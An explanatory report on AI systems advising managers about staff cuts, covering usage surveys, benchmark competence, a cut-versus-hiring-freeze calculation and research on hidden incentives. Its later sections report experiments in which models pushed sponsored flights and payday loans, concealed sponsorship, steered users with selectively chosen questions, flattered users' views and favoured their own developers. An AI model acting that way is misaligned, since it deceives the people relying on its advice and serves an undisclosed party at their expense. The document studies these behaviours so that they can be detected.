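# When an AI recommends cutting staff: sound analysis, hidden incentives, and how to audit the advice

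## How AI systems came to advise on workforce cuts, and what can bend their advice

A recommended cut is an AI system's advice to reduce a workforce, whether by a number of posts, a department or specific people. The user, who asks for the advice, is usually a manager acting for a company. Managers used to take such questions to consultants, finance departments and human-resources (HR) staff. Now they can paste a budget and a staff list into a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT and get an answer, with reasons, in about a minute.

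"Should we cut staff?" can mean three different questions, and each needs different facts. Whether to cut at all depends on whether revenue is falling, whether the work is still necessary, and whether a hiring freeze would be enough. How many posts to cut depends on forecasts of the workload, how much of it software can take over, and how many people will leave anyway. Which people should go depends on skills, performance and length of service, within the limits of employment law. An AI system may be good at answering one of these questions and poor at another. It is also easy to skip the first two. A manager who asks for the 12 weakest performers in a department of 60 has already assumed that cuts are needed and that 12 is the right number, and a chatbot may simply produce the list.

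### How common the practice is

Firms used software to manage workers well before they used chatbots. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of them said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. Not all of these tools use AI. The OECD's list of 15 uses includes allocating shifts, tracking work speed, setting targets and sanctioning poor performance, but not layoffs. Still, firms with such tools were already collecting much of the data that an adviser on layoffs would use.

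The most familiar figures on AI and layoffs come from Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, a survey of 1,342 US managers that the company, a commercial résumé site, commissioned in June 2025. Of these managers, 65% used AI at work, and 94% of the AI users relied on it for decisions about the people who report to them. Within that last group, 66% (about 40% of all managers surveyed) used it to determine layoffs, and 64% used it to decide on terminations. More than a fifth of those who used AI to manage people said they often or always let it decide without human input. The published results do not separate managers who had a chatbot tidy up a table of performance scores from those who asked it whom to fire.

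A year later another résumé site put a narrower question to a narrower group. ResumeTemplates.com (2026), in *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off*, surveyed 1,000 US managers at companies with more than 500 employees, all of whom already used AI for decisions about their staff. Of these, 59% used it to help decide whom to lay off, and 43% had at least occasionally let it make a layoff decision with no human review. Some 91% said they would override a recommendation they disagreed with, which is less comforting than it sounds, since a manager who skips the review has no occasion to disagree. (The step down from 66% to 59% is no sign of a decline. The two sites sampled different kinds of manager.)

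In the 2026 survey, 44% of the managers had been asked to assess whether AI could replace a role. Three quarters of those concluded that it could, and 30% replaced the role. One in five of all the managers had used AI to assess whether AI could do a person's job, which in effect meant using an AI product to estimate demand for AI products. Neither site published a figure for managers who ask an AI how many roles to cut.

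Two other surveys suggest different levels of AI use. For *2025 Global Severance and Workforce Transition* (2025), Randstad RiseSmart surveyed 520 decision-makers in Australia, Germany, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its parent, Randstad Enterprise, which sells HR services, reported that 56% of US employers and 22% of German ones used AI to make downsizing decisions, though the national figures are rough because the sample was split among five countries. The most common use, at 68%, was looking up industry norms, facts and practices. SHRM, the US professional body for HR staff, found much less AI use when it surveyed the HR field in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Only 39% of respondents had AI in their HR function at all, mostly for recruiting, and the typical tasks were routine, such as reading résumés and scheduling interviews.

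Both findings could be accurate, because SHRM asked HR professionals what their departments had adopted, while Resume Builder asked managers what they did themselves. Among the AI users in Resume Builder's sample, 53% relied mainly on ChatGPT, which a manager can use without telling HR. Still, all of these answers are self-reported, and every survey here that asks about layoffs comes from a company that sells to either job-seekers or employers. These surveys support the claim that the practice is common among US managers who already use AI to manage people, but nobody has a good estimate for managers in general.

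Companies will have many occasions to ask AI about staff cuts. *Why IT leaders need to be involved in layoff decision-making* (McEachran, 2026) cites a survey by the consulting firm Mercer in which 99% of 825 top executives expected to reduce headcount within two years. In November 2026, Michael Ioffe, chief executive of the start-up Arist, predicted that within a few years AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, will recommend most significant changes in large companies, including layoffs, though an executive would still make the final decision. His forecast deserves some skepticism because it concerns his own company's market, but *AI could soon be telling CEOs whom to lay off* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Arist already works with more than 15% of the Fortune 500, and that its agents interview employees, search company data and propose solutions.

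### How an answer takes shape

A chatbot's advice has several sources, and different people control them. The earliest source is the text used to train the AI model. The developer (the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic) has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of a huge amount of writing, and adjusts it until it predicts well. That writing probably includes annual reports, business journalism, management textbooks and layoff memos. Much of what the model can usefully tell a manager about running a company comes from this text. The text may also give the model a learned leaning, which is a tendency to favour certain answers that it acquired in training, whether or not anyone intended it. If most articles about troubled companies end in job cuts, the model may suggest job cuts whenever a user describes a troubled company.

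The developer then has people compare the model's answers and trains it further to produce more of the kind they prefer. This turns a text predictor into a system that answers questions politely and to the point. It can also produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to support what the user already seems to think or want, because people often rate agreement highly. The raters' own views on layoffs may add to a leaning the model has learned. Layoff advice is also hard to rate, because a rater can check the arithmetic on the spot but can't check whether cutting 12 support staff will turn out to be a mistake.

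Training can bias the advice in two further ways. A developer could reward answers that sell more of its products. This would be a commercial interest, which arises whenever the operator, the developer or an advertiser earns more from one answer than from another. Training could also leave the model with a hidden objective, an undisclosed goal that shapes its behaviour. Ratings cover only what the model writes, so a model with such a goal could score well as long as its answers looked right.

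After a model is trained, its advice can also be influenced by the operator, the company that builds a product on it. An HR-software firm, for example, may write standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that the user may never see. Many such instructions are harmless and deal with tone, format or topics to avoid. But one instruction to suggest the firm's automation package wherever it might fit is enough to introduce a commercial interest, without any retraining. When a manager uses ChatGPT directly, the developer and the operator are the same company.

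The user then supplies a question and perhaps some documents. If a spreadsheet lists salaries but leaves out what each team brings in, the staff will look like pure cost, and the advice may favor cuts even without a hidden incentive. The question's wording also matters, because a sycophantic model will tend to answer "where could we save money?" differently from "help me make the case for a smaller team". An agent gathers evidence itself, so the user controls less of this stage. According to Sataua, Arist's agents can decide whom to interview and weigh the responses against tenure, performance and past engagement scores. A bias in that selection would look to the executive like a finding. Ioffe says the agents push back when an executive frames a question to get a particular answer, but the article offers no other evidence for this.

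These pulls are all hidden incentives, meaning influences on the advice, other than the user's stated goal and the facts, that nobody tells the user about. They need not be deliberate. A manager who writes "I have to save 10% by June" has stated a goal, so an answer that serves it does what the manager asked. But if the same figures would have produced a different answer for a manager who sounded reluctant, something other than the goal and the facts is influencing the advice.

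Many recent systems also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links this technique to significant gains in capability, particularly in mathematics, coding and science. A manager who can read the steps has more information than one who sees only a number. But the steps come from the same model, with the same training and instructions, so anything that distorts the answer can also distort the reasons given for it.

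### Why the user cannot tell

When the manager reads "cut 12 of the 60 posts", nothing in the text shows which parts of the advice came from the spreadsheet, which from the habits of business writing and which from an operator's instruction. A sound analysis and a sales pitch can include the same cost per customer call and sound equally confident. Asking the chatbot whether it is biased helps only a little, because the same process produces its answer.

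In one experiment, most shoppers did not report noticing a chatbot's bias toward sponsored products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes how 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each chose one from a real catalogue. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsorship carried no information about quality. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of that group reported any bias. When the chatbot was also instructed to conceal its intent, the share who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, and the share who reported bias fell to 14.6%.

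A manager deciding whether to cut jobs will presumably think harder than someone choosing a free book, and consult colleagues. But readers know their own taste, while the manager has little to check a forecast of a department's workload against until months later.

A Delaware court found that an executive had relied on a chatbot in a contract dispute that led to the dismissal of three studio leaders, though not to a general staff cut. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, had bought a studio and stood to owe up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, wanted to avoid paying. Vice Chancellor Will found in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (2026) that ChatGPT first answered that the payment would be "difficult to cancel". When Kim later asked how to proceed if talks with the studio failed, the chatbot drew up a strategy that included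 locking down the game's publishing rights and preparing materials for a legal defence. Krafton followed most of it and dismissed the three leaders. Will ruled that this breached the contract.

The strategy may have been sycophancy, or it may equally have been a straightforward answer to a new question, since Kim had moved from asking whether the payment could be avoided to asking what to do next. Kim had deleted the chat that contained the discouraging answer, so the two requests can no longer be fully compared.

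### The competing explanations

Suppose, then, that an AI system has recommended cutting 12 of 60 support posts. Five explanations compete:

- Sound analysis: the manager's figures, together with what the model knows about such businesses, really do point to 12 posts too many.
- Commercial interest: the operator, the developer or an advertiser earns more if the company cuts the posts, perhaps because it sells the software that would take over the calls.
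- Learned leaning: training left the model inclined to recommend cuts, or automation, in cases that look like this one.
- Sycophancy: something in the question suggested that the manager had already decided, and the answer went along.
- Hidden objective: the cut serves a goal that the model acquired in training and does not disclose.

Several of these can apply at once. An operator's instruction may push the advice in the same direction as a phrase in the manager's question, and both may agree with the figures. They can also conflict. A model whose training left it reluctant to recommend job losses would lean toward keeping people, and if nobody tells the manager, that leaning is also a hidden incentive.

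Biased advice can still be correct. The firm that sells call-handling software may be right that the software does the work of 12 people. In the book experiment, the researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of their chosen book, and the people the chatbot had steered kept their books about as often as the others. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points, so most of those who had wanted their book still did. This is only weak evidence that they had chosen well, since they never found out how much they would have liked the books the chatbot passed over.

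Advice can also be wrong without any hidden influence, as when the spreadsheet omits the revenue that the support team protects. A manager therefore has to check separately what influenced the advice and whether it is right. The results of actual cuts can help a manager judge whether the advice is right, but they reveal little about what influenced it.

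## The case that the recommendation is sound analysis

The simplest explanation for a recommended cut is that the company employs more people than it needs. On this view, the manager should treat the advice like a good consultant's and look for hidden incentives only if the figures don't support it.

Pay is usually the largest cost in a support department, so even an unbiased search for savings will soon lead to headcount. A model can go through every line of the accounts and three years of call logs before it answers, which few managers have time to do. It also has no personal ties to the staff. A department head judging whether a team is too big has colleagues to protect, a budget to defend and perhaps last year's hiring to justify. If an adviser without those ties recommends cuts more often than managers do, the difference may come from the managers' bias.

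### How well models analyse a business

This argument depends on the model being competent, and the evidence on that improved quickly in 2026. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a test in which 12 licensed accountants, with about five and a half years' experience on average, worked through four month-end closes. Each close required them to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the arithmetic and deliver a table of results. The accountants scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, taking no more than ten minutes on each.

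The human score is low partly because the tasks were originally designed to make AI models fail, with many small requirements and errors that compound when someone misses one. The people who wrote the tasks expected a junior accountant to score only 30%. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company, and nobody tested them on dealing with clients. Mercor, which ran the study, sells evaluations and expert-made data, so it has no obvious reason to make experts look bad. Despite the study's limits, a manager who doubts that an AI can add up a department's costs correctly is probably out of date.

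Consulting work is closer to the question of how many people a firm needs. *APEX-Agents* (2026) tests AI agents on a standard set of tasks that investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers based on their own kind of work. In January 2026 the best model completed 22.7% of the consulting tasks at the first attempt. By September, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for management consulting agents*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 80.0%. In one sample task, the agent has to use a chart of market shares and a table of customers to calculate, among other things, how much revenue one segment would bring in if it reached its target share. A review of staffing costs involves a good deal of similar analysis.

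Part of that jump comes from changes to the test. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mercor rewrote tasks so that each had one correct answer, and added missing information to the files. The revised test also showed that models are inconsistent. When the researchers ran each task four times, the most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got all four runs right on only 56.3% of tasks. Sometimes a model found the relevant detail in messy correspondence in one run and never looked for it in the next. A manager who asks once can't tell which kind of run produced the answer.

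Results in finance are similar. On November 19, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, a test of financial analysts' core tasks, with 69.47% accuracy at $4.83 and about three and a half minutes per task. In April, *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark built with 502 current and former investment bankers, had found AI systems too unreliable to take over real banking workflows entirely. Models have improved since, but somebody should check the work of a system that gets seven tasks in ten right, especially when the task is to decide on 24 people's jobs.

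### Advice to real businesses

Asking a competent adviser may not improve a business's performance. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya. They gave one group a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp and the other a standard business guide, then surveyed both groups four times over two months about revenue and profit.

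On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results vary from business to business), so the effect could have been a small benefit or a smaller harm. But among owners whose businesses had been performing below the median, the adviser lowered revenue and profit by nearly 10%. Those above the median may have gained about 15%, though the confidence interval for that group just included zero.

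The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, attributes the split to which parts of the advice the owners chose to carry out, since both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. According to Columbia Business School, the weaker owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, while the stronger ones tended to pick suggestions that fitted their circumstances. The 2024 draft had instead attributed the split to the weaker owners asking for help with harder problems.

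GPT-4 dates from early 2023, and many of these businesses earned less than $350 a month, so the trial is a poor guide to the quality of a 2026 model's advice to a company with a support department. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson et al., 2026), a trial with entrepreneurs in Kampala registered in June, may help. The earlier trial's finding about the people who receive advice is more likely to still apply. "Reduce headcount" is about as generic as "cut prices". It may save one firm and ruin another with the same symptoms, and the general quality of the advice does little to protect a manager who can't tell which firm is which.

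### What a sound recommendation has to contain

A manager can at least check whether the recommendation covers everything that decides if a cut pays. For the first year the sum is:

first-year gain = (n × w) − S − A − (q × R × m)

Here n is the number of posts cut, and w is the yearly cost of one post, including benefits and payroll taxes. S is the total of one-off costs, mainly severance, and A is the yearly cost of whatever takes over the work, such as an AI licence. The last term is the profit lost when customers leave, where q is the share of revenue lost, R is yearly revenue, and m is the margin, the part of each dollar of revenue left after costs that vary with sales.

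A hypothetical firm has 60 support staff who each cost $70,000 a year, and an AI advises cutting 24 of them. The cut saves 24 × $70,000, or $1.68 million a year. Severance costs $480,000 and the AI licence $300,000, so the net saving in the first year is $900,000.

The recommendation looks excellent before accounting for lost revenue. The firm has $40 million in revenue at a 70% margin, so each 1% of revenue it loses costs $280,000. If thinner support drives away about 3.2% of revenue, that wipes out the first-year gain. In the second year the firm pays no severance, so the gain before lost revenue rises to $1.38 million and the break-even loss rises to about 4.9%.

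The term n × w also depends on the assumption that the work of 24 people disappears. A sound recommendation must specify that work (such as password resets or order tracking) and who will do the rest. The 24 posts are 40% of the department. If the software handles only 30% of the workload, the remaining 36 people must do the work of 42, or about 17% more each. Either customers wait longer, which raises q, or the firm starts hiring again, which lowers n after it has paid severance.

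Single figures also hide risk. Suppose the manager thinks revenue losses of 0%, 2% and 6% are equally likely. The first-year results would be a gain of $900,000, a gain of $340,000 and a loss of $780,000. The average is positive, at about $153,000, but there is a one-in-three chance that the firm dismisses 24 people and ends the year worse off. The same spreadsheet can be summarized as "this will save $900,000" or as "this will probably save money, with a one-in-three chance of a large loss".

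Finally, the recommendation has to compare the cut with alternatives, most obviously a hiring freeze. If 20% of the staff leave each year, 12 of the 60 will go within a year anyway, and the firm can keep their posts empty without paying severance. Because they leave gradually, the firm saves only about half of their yearly cost in the first year. The table assumes that the firm buys the same AI licence in both cases, the freeze continues into a second year with the same turnover, and no customers leave.

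| | Posts gone after 1 year | Posts gone after 2 years | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut 24 posts at once | 24 | 24 | $900,000 | $1,380,000 |
| Hiring freeze | 12 | about 22 | $120,000 | about $880,000 |

The immediate cut leaves the firm about $1.28 million better off over two years than the freeze does. That may well be decisive if the firm is short of cash, but the advantage disappears if the cut costs the firm about an extra 2.3% of its revenue each year compared with the freeze.

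The hiring freeze shrinks the department to nearly the same size, but gradually. After six months, with about six people gone, the manager can tell from waiting times whether the software is handling the work, and the firm can resume hiring if it isn't. The drawback is that the firm doesn't choose who leaves, and the best support staff may be the first to find other jobs. But if the AI never mentions a freeze, it hasn't shown that 24 layoffs are the best option, even if every figure it gives is correct.

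### What the files leave out

q matters a great deal and is the least likely of the formula's inputs to be in the files. The accounts contain salaries, severance terms and the price of the licence, but no record of which customers would leave after a cut. A staff list won't show that one of the 24 is the only person a major client trusts.

This limits what the benchmark scores can support. In the revised APEX-Agents, the files contain everything an agent needs to reach the one correct answer, and the remaining difficulty is finding that information. Even so, Bennett and colleagues found that Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the correspondence in only about 15% of runs, although they were told that it could contain useful context. In a real company, a necessary fact may not be in anyone's correspondence, and a good analyst would ask for it or say that the answer depends on it.

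Simulated companies come closer to that problem. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts AI agents in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million in cash and no customers. The agents set prices, buy advertising and decide how much to spend on customer support, but they can't see how satisfied customers are. When support falls short, unresolved problems lower customers' opinion of the product. Some customers cancel, the company's reputation suffers, and fewer new customers arrive. Spending less on support therefore saves cash immediately, while the resulting losses come later and aren't recorded as support costs.

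Most models did badly. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished their best runs with more cash than they started with, and none matched a rule-based program that used no AI model. Claude Opus 4.7 turned fairly early to cutting spending and preserving cash, a habit that should worry a manager asking about layoffs.

In *CEO Arena* (2026), eight AI chief executives competed in one simulated market for 500 days, and most had negative average returns. Competition may explain part of these losses, because rivals responded with their own prices and spending.

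Neither simulation can tell a real firm how many customers it would lose, since the designers chose how strongly customers react. The models in *CEO-Bench* date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But these results do suggest that skill at closing the books, where the best models now beat accountants, is a different thing from skill at running a business whose most important facts are hidden and whose mistakes surface months later. (Real companies' experience after AI-related cuts is a separate matter.)

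Managers can supply some of what is missing. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested nine models on investment-management tasks and found that expert-written procedures raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528. Procedures the models wrote for themselves often didn't help. Workforce planning is a different task, but a manager will probably get a better analysis by giving the model the formula above, the turnover rate and whatever the firm knows about why customers leave than by uploading a salary list and asking where to save.

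### Forecasting the work and the losses

Even with complete files, somebody has to forecast next year's workload. Little research has tested how well models predict demand for labour, and the results are mixed.

Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, gave three models the recent history of US job postings in 55 sectors and asked them to continue the series through 2024 and 2025. They compared the forecasts with a moving average, which predicts the mean of the last three observations. On quarterly data, the moving average was more accurate than every model. Its mean squared error was 525.60, against 1,205.93 for the best AI result, or typical misses of roughly 23 and 35 index points. Postings tend to stay near their recent level over short periods, and the models' forecasts moved too much.

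On yearly data the ranking reversed, with an error of 655.91 for the best model and 1,524.66 for the moving average. The form of the question also mattered a great deal. When asked for quarterly growth multipliers instead of levels, GPT-4o-mini gave a few answers so far off that its average error was a 30-digit number.

All three models in that benchmark (GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1) are now very old, and later models have done better on a related task. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents on 16 US economic indicators. The agents made estimates every hour in the weeks before the official figures came out, so they couldn't have memorised the answers. For figures released from December 2025 to May 2026, GPT-5 tied overall with Bloomberg's survey of professional economists. All four agents roughly matched the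 economists on the two labour-market indicators, payrolls and the unemployment rate, but most did worse than the economists on consumer spending and prices.

Matching professional economists is impressive, but it is easier to forecast a national unemployment rate a few weeks before publication than one firm's call volume next spring. Thousands of people publish evidence about unemployment, while call volume may depend on a product launch that only the sales director knows about. For a stable support department, the manager should at least ask whether the AI's workload forecast has beaten a simple average of the last three quarters.

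Forecasting the revenue loss q is different because it means predicting the effect of an action. The evidence on this kind of forecast is newer and more favourable to the AI. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave models the plans of economic studies and compared their predictions with results released after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. The models' forecasts were substantially more accurate than assuming no effect, and more accurate than assuming the average effect found in other papers. Forecasts based on longer study plans were more accurate, which again suggests that a manager should give the model as much detail as possible.

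An error of 0.053 standard deviations is small by research standards, but it may be large for a firm deciding whether to cut. In the Kenyan trial, a fall of 0.09 standard deviations meant nearly 10% less revenue or profit for the weaker businesses. The conversion would be different at a larger and steadier company, but the invented firm's first-year gain disappears at a revenue loss of 3.2%, so a reasonably accurate forecast of q could still be wrong about whether the cut produces a gain that year. The AI should therefore give a range for q and cite the evidence behind it, such as what happened to cancellations the last time the support team was short-staffed.

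## The case that the recommendation serves a seller's interest

In the support-department example, the firm would pay the seller $300,000 for the AI licence. If the seller also supplies the assistant that recommended the cut, it earns more when the firm replaces 24 people than when the firm keeps them for now. That incentive could change the advice without anyone telling the manager.

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence in a way that makes the worry testable. Applied to layoffs, the definition is:

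commercial influence = P(cut | the seller intervenes) − P(cut | nobody intervenes)

Suppose that, given the same manager and the same files, a vendor's assistant recommends the cut in 70 out of 100 runs, and the same model without the vendor's instructions recommends it in 50. The instructions raise the probability of the recommendation by 20 percentage points. That is a large influence, but most of those 70 recommendations would have come anyway.

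### Who earns what

The operator has the most direct means of influence, because it writes the standing instructions. Whether it gains from layoffs depends on how it charges. A company that sells call-handling software has an interest in seeing the posts cut, while one that sells HR software for a monthly fee per employee loses a little revenue with every layoff. At $50 per employee per month, cutting 24 people would cost it $14,400 a year. If the same company also sold the $300,000 licence, the licence would outweigh that loss.

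An advertiser pays to reach the manager when they are asking for advice. It might buy a labelled box under the answer, which leaves the advice unchanged, or a favourable mention that becomes part of the advice. The developer sells the model, so it gains when a firm moves work from people to software that runs on that model.

In economics, a principal is the person an agent is supposed to act for. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principal" for one the user didn't appoint.

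### A mild instruction to favour a sponsor

The most detailed evidence on how models handle these conflicts comes from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 23 models acted as flight-booking assistants for a company that earns commission from certain airlines. Their standing instructions suggested, but did not require, that they prioritise those airlines. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline couldn't explain the result.

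Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference. Models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers whose messages suggested a privileged background, against 49% for disadvantaged customers. Like the privileged customers, a company with a 60-person support department presumably looks able to pay.

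The choice between two flights is one of seven conflicts of interest that Wu and colleagues identified using US advertising rules and a theory of cooperative conversation. The right-hand column below gives an invented counterpart for each in layoff advice, but the researchers tested only the consumer versions.

| Conflict | Possible counterpart in advice on support staff |
|---|---|
| Recommending the more expensive of two equal products because it is sponsored | Recommending the operator's software when a cheaper tool would do |
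| Bringing up a sponsored product when the user has asked for another | Suggesting automation when the manager asked for help with a hiring freeze |
| Describing the sponsored product in biased terms | Calling the software "transformative" and the current team "costly" |
| Hiding the sponsorship | Not mentioning that the operator sells the software |
| Hiding a flaw in the sponsored product | Leaving out that the software handles only 30% of the workload |
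| Recommending a paid service for a task the model could do itself | Promoting a workforce-planning package when the manager wanted a calculation |
| Recommending a sponsored service that is likely to harm the user | Recommending a cut that will probably lose the firm more than it saves |

In a second experiment, the customer asked for a specific flight on an airline that paid no commission. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the customer and on whether the model reasoned first. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, so a customer who checked those details would have found no errors.

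When the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus had one of the better records on the recommendation itself, but it concealed the sponsorship in at least 95% of these cases. The models hid the price less often, 21% of the time on average, and those that hid it most often were mostly weaker models.

The sixth conflict was milder. When a student asked for help with a maths problem, every model solved it, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a sponsored study service in 47% of its answers, while GPT-5.1 never did.

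The loan test is more troubling. A customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1% of trials. Every other model in the test recommended them at least 60% of the time.

View from the Wing's travel-blog post *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that these models were doing as they were told. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best and that the customers never asked about sponsorship. The objection is right that the experiment provides no evidence of real products steering real travellers, since the researchers wrote the instructions themselves.

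But obedience doesn't explain the loan result, because the instruction applied only when a loan was necessary for the user's benefit. It also doesn't explain how some models responded when Wu and colleagues told them to act only in the customer's interest. Many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, as they should, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time.

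### Does a bigger commission buy more bias?

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models weigh the company's gain against the customer's loss. They set the commission at 1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price, varied the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000, and fitted this equation to the recommendations:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c₁ − c₂)/w + γ × r × c₂)

The prices of the cheap and the sponsored flight are c₁ and c₂, w is the customer's wealth, and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first term, α, is the model's tendency to recommend the sponsored flight before the customer's loss and the company's commission are counted. A high β means that the customer's loss strongly affects the recommendation, and a high γ means that the company's commission does. The loss is divided by wealth, so an extra $400 counts as 1 for a customer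 who has $400 and as 0.002 for one who has $200,000.

Models generally responded more to the customer's loss (β) than to the commission (γ). With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro had a β of 2.57 and a γ of 0.01, while GPT-5.1 had 0.81 and 0.35. Much of the bias was in what Wu and colleagues report as a base rate (α), which was 1.00 for Grok 4.1 Fast and zero for Claude 4.5 Opus with reasoning.

For many of these models, a mild request to favour the sponsor mattered more than how much the sponsor paid, so a small commission is little reassurance. The effect of commission may be understated, because a model that already recommends the sponsored flight nearly every time can't recommend it much more often at a higher rate. The customer's finances restrained most models to some degree. When the customer could afford only the cheap ticket, the average rate of sponsored recommendations was 21.4%.

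### Tests of newer models

Newer models have since replaced the ones in this experiment, and the later evidence is more mixed. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-6-sol asked a simulated shopper one question, and then a separate recommender that didn't know who the sponsor was chose a product. Telling gpt-6-sol that the platform profited from one product, but to stay helpful, changed none of the 40 choices. Telling it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's raised the sponsored product's share of choices from 40% to 70%.

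One of Li's examples shows how a single question can do this. A shopper cares most about a feature on which headphone A is clearly better than headphone B. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more, and the shopper truthfully answers "comfort", on which B is better. The recommender then picks B, although by the shopper's own priorities A is worth 0.760 and B 0.525. Every statement in the conversation is true, and the recommendation follows from the answer. An assistant could do the same to a manager by asking whether cost or response time matters more, but not which customers might leave.

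Li's test is small and artificial, with two products per task and invented preferences. The result for the mild instruction may mean that newer models resist commercial hints better, or only that choosing a question gives them less room for bias than choosing a flight.

A second test found a large effect even though the AI was not told to favour anyone. In *CAVEAT* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, set to low reasoning effort, shopped for a user in a simulated store. It bought the best product every time until the store placed clearly labelled sponsored products near the top of the search results. Its success rate then fell to 63.3%. In a related test, the agent bought a certain inferior product in none of 60 trials when it had no sponsored slot, and in 48 of 60 when it had one.

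*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents penalised products tagged as sponsored, so the prominent position may explain more of the newer result than the label does. An agent that a manager sends to price call-handling software may pick up the search page's bias, even if the agent's operator and developer are neutral.

The role an operator assigns to the assistant may also matter. *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) concludes that role assignment induces sponsorship bias. By Li's account, the experiment varied which party a shopping agent acted for. If the same holds for workforce advice, a model introduced as a software vendor's adviser could answer differently from one introduced as the manager's analyst, even with the same staff list.

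Users can counter sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, 2026) repeated the flight experiment on twelve models and found that asking for a comparison table removed most of them.

### Do models favour their own maker?

Even without a sponsor, the developer's own interest could affect the advice. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with benchmark results. The models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, or roughly one place in every five rankings. OpenAI's models showed the strongest bias.

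*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern from Dubash and Friedler. The researchers asked models for the probability that the AI bubble would burst within five years, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The comparison is probably unfair to Anthropic, because the researchers developed their tests mainly on Claude. The disagreement between the two studies suggests that a model can favour its maker in one task and not in another.

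Their test of career advice is closer to a staffing decision. The user had an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape their own jobs, which makes a dull offer look better. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was considering leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic. An AI could make a biased case for layoffs in the same way, by choosing genuine studies and summarising them to support one answer.

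Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when Anthropic made the offer. Most of the other models mentioned one less than 1% of the time, though some of them had no bias to disclose.

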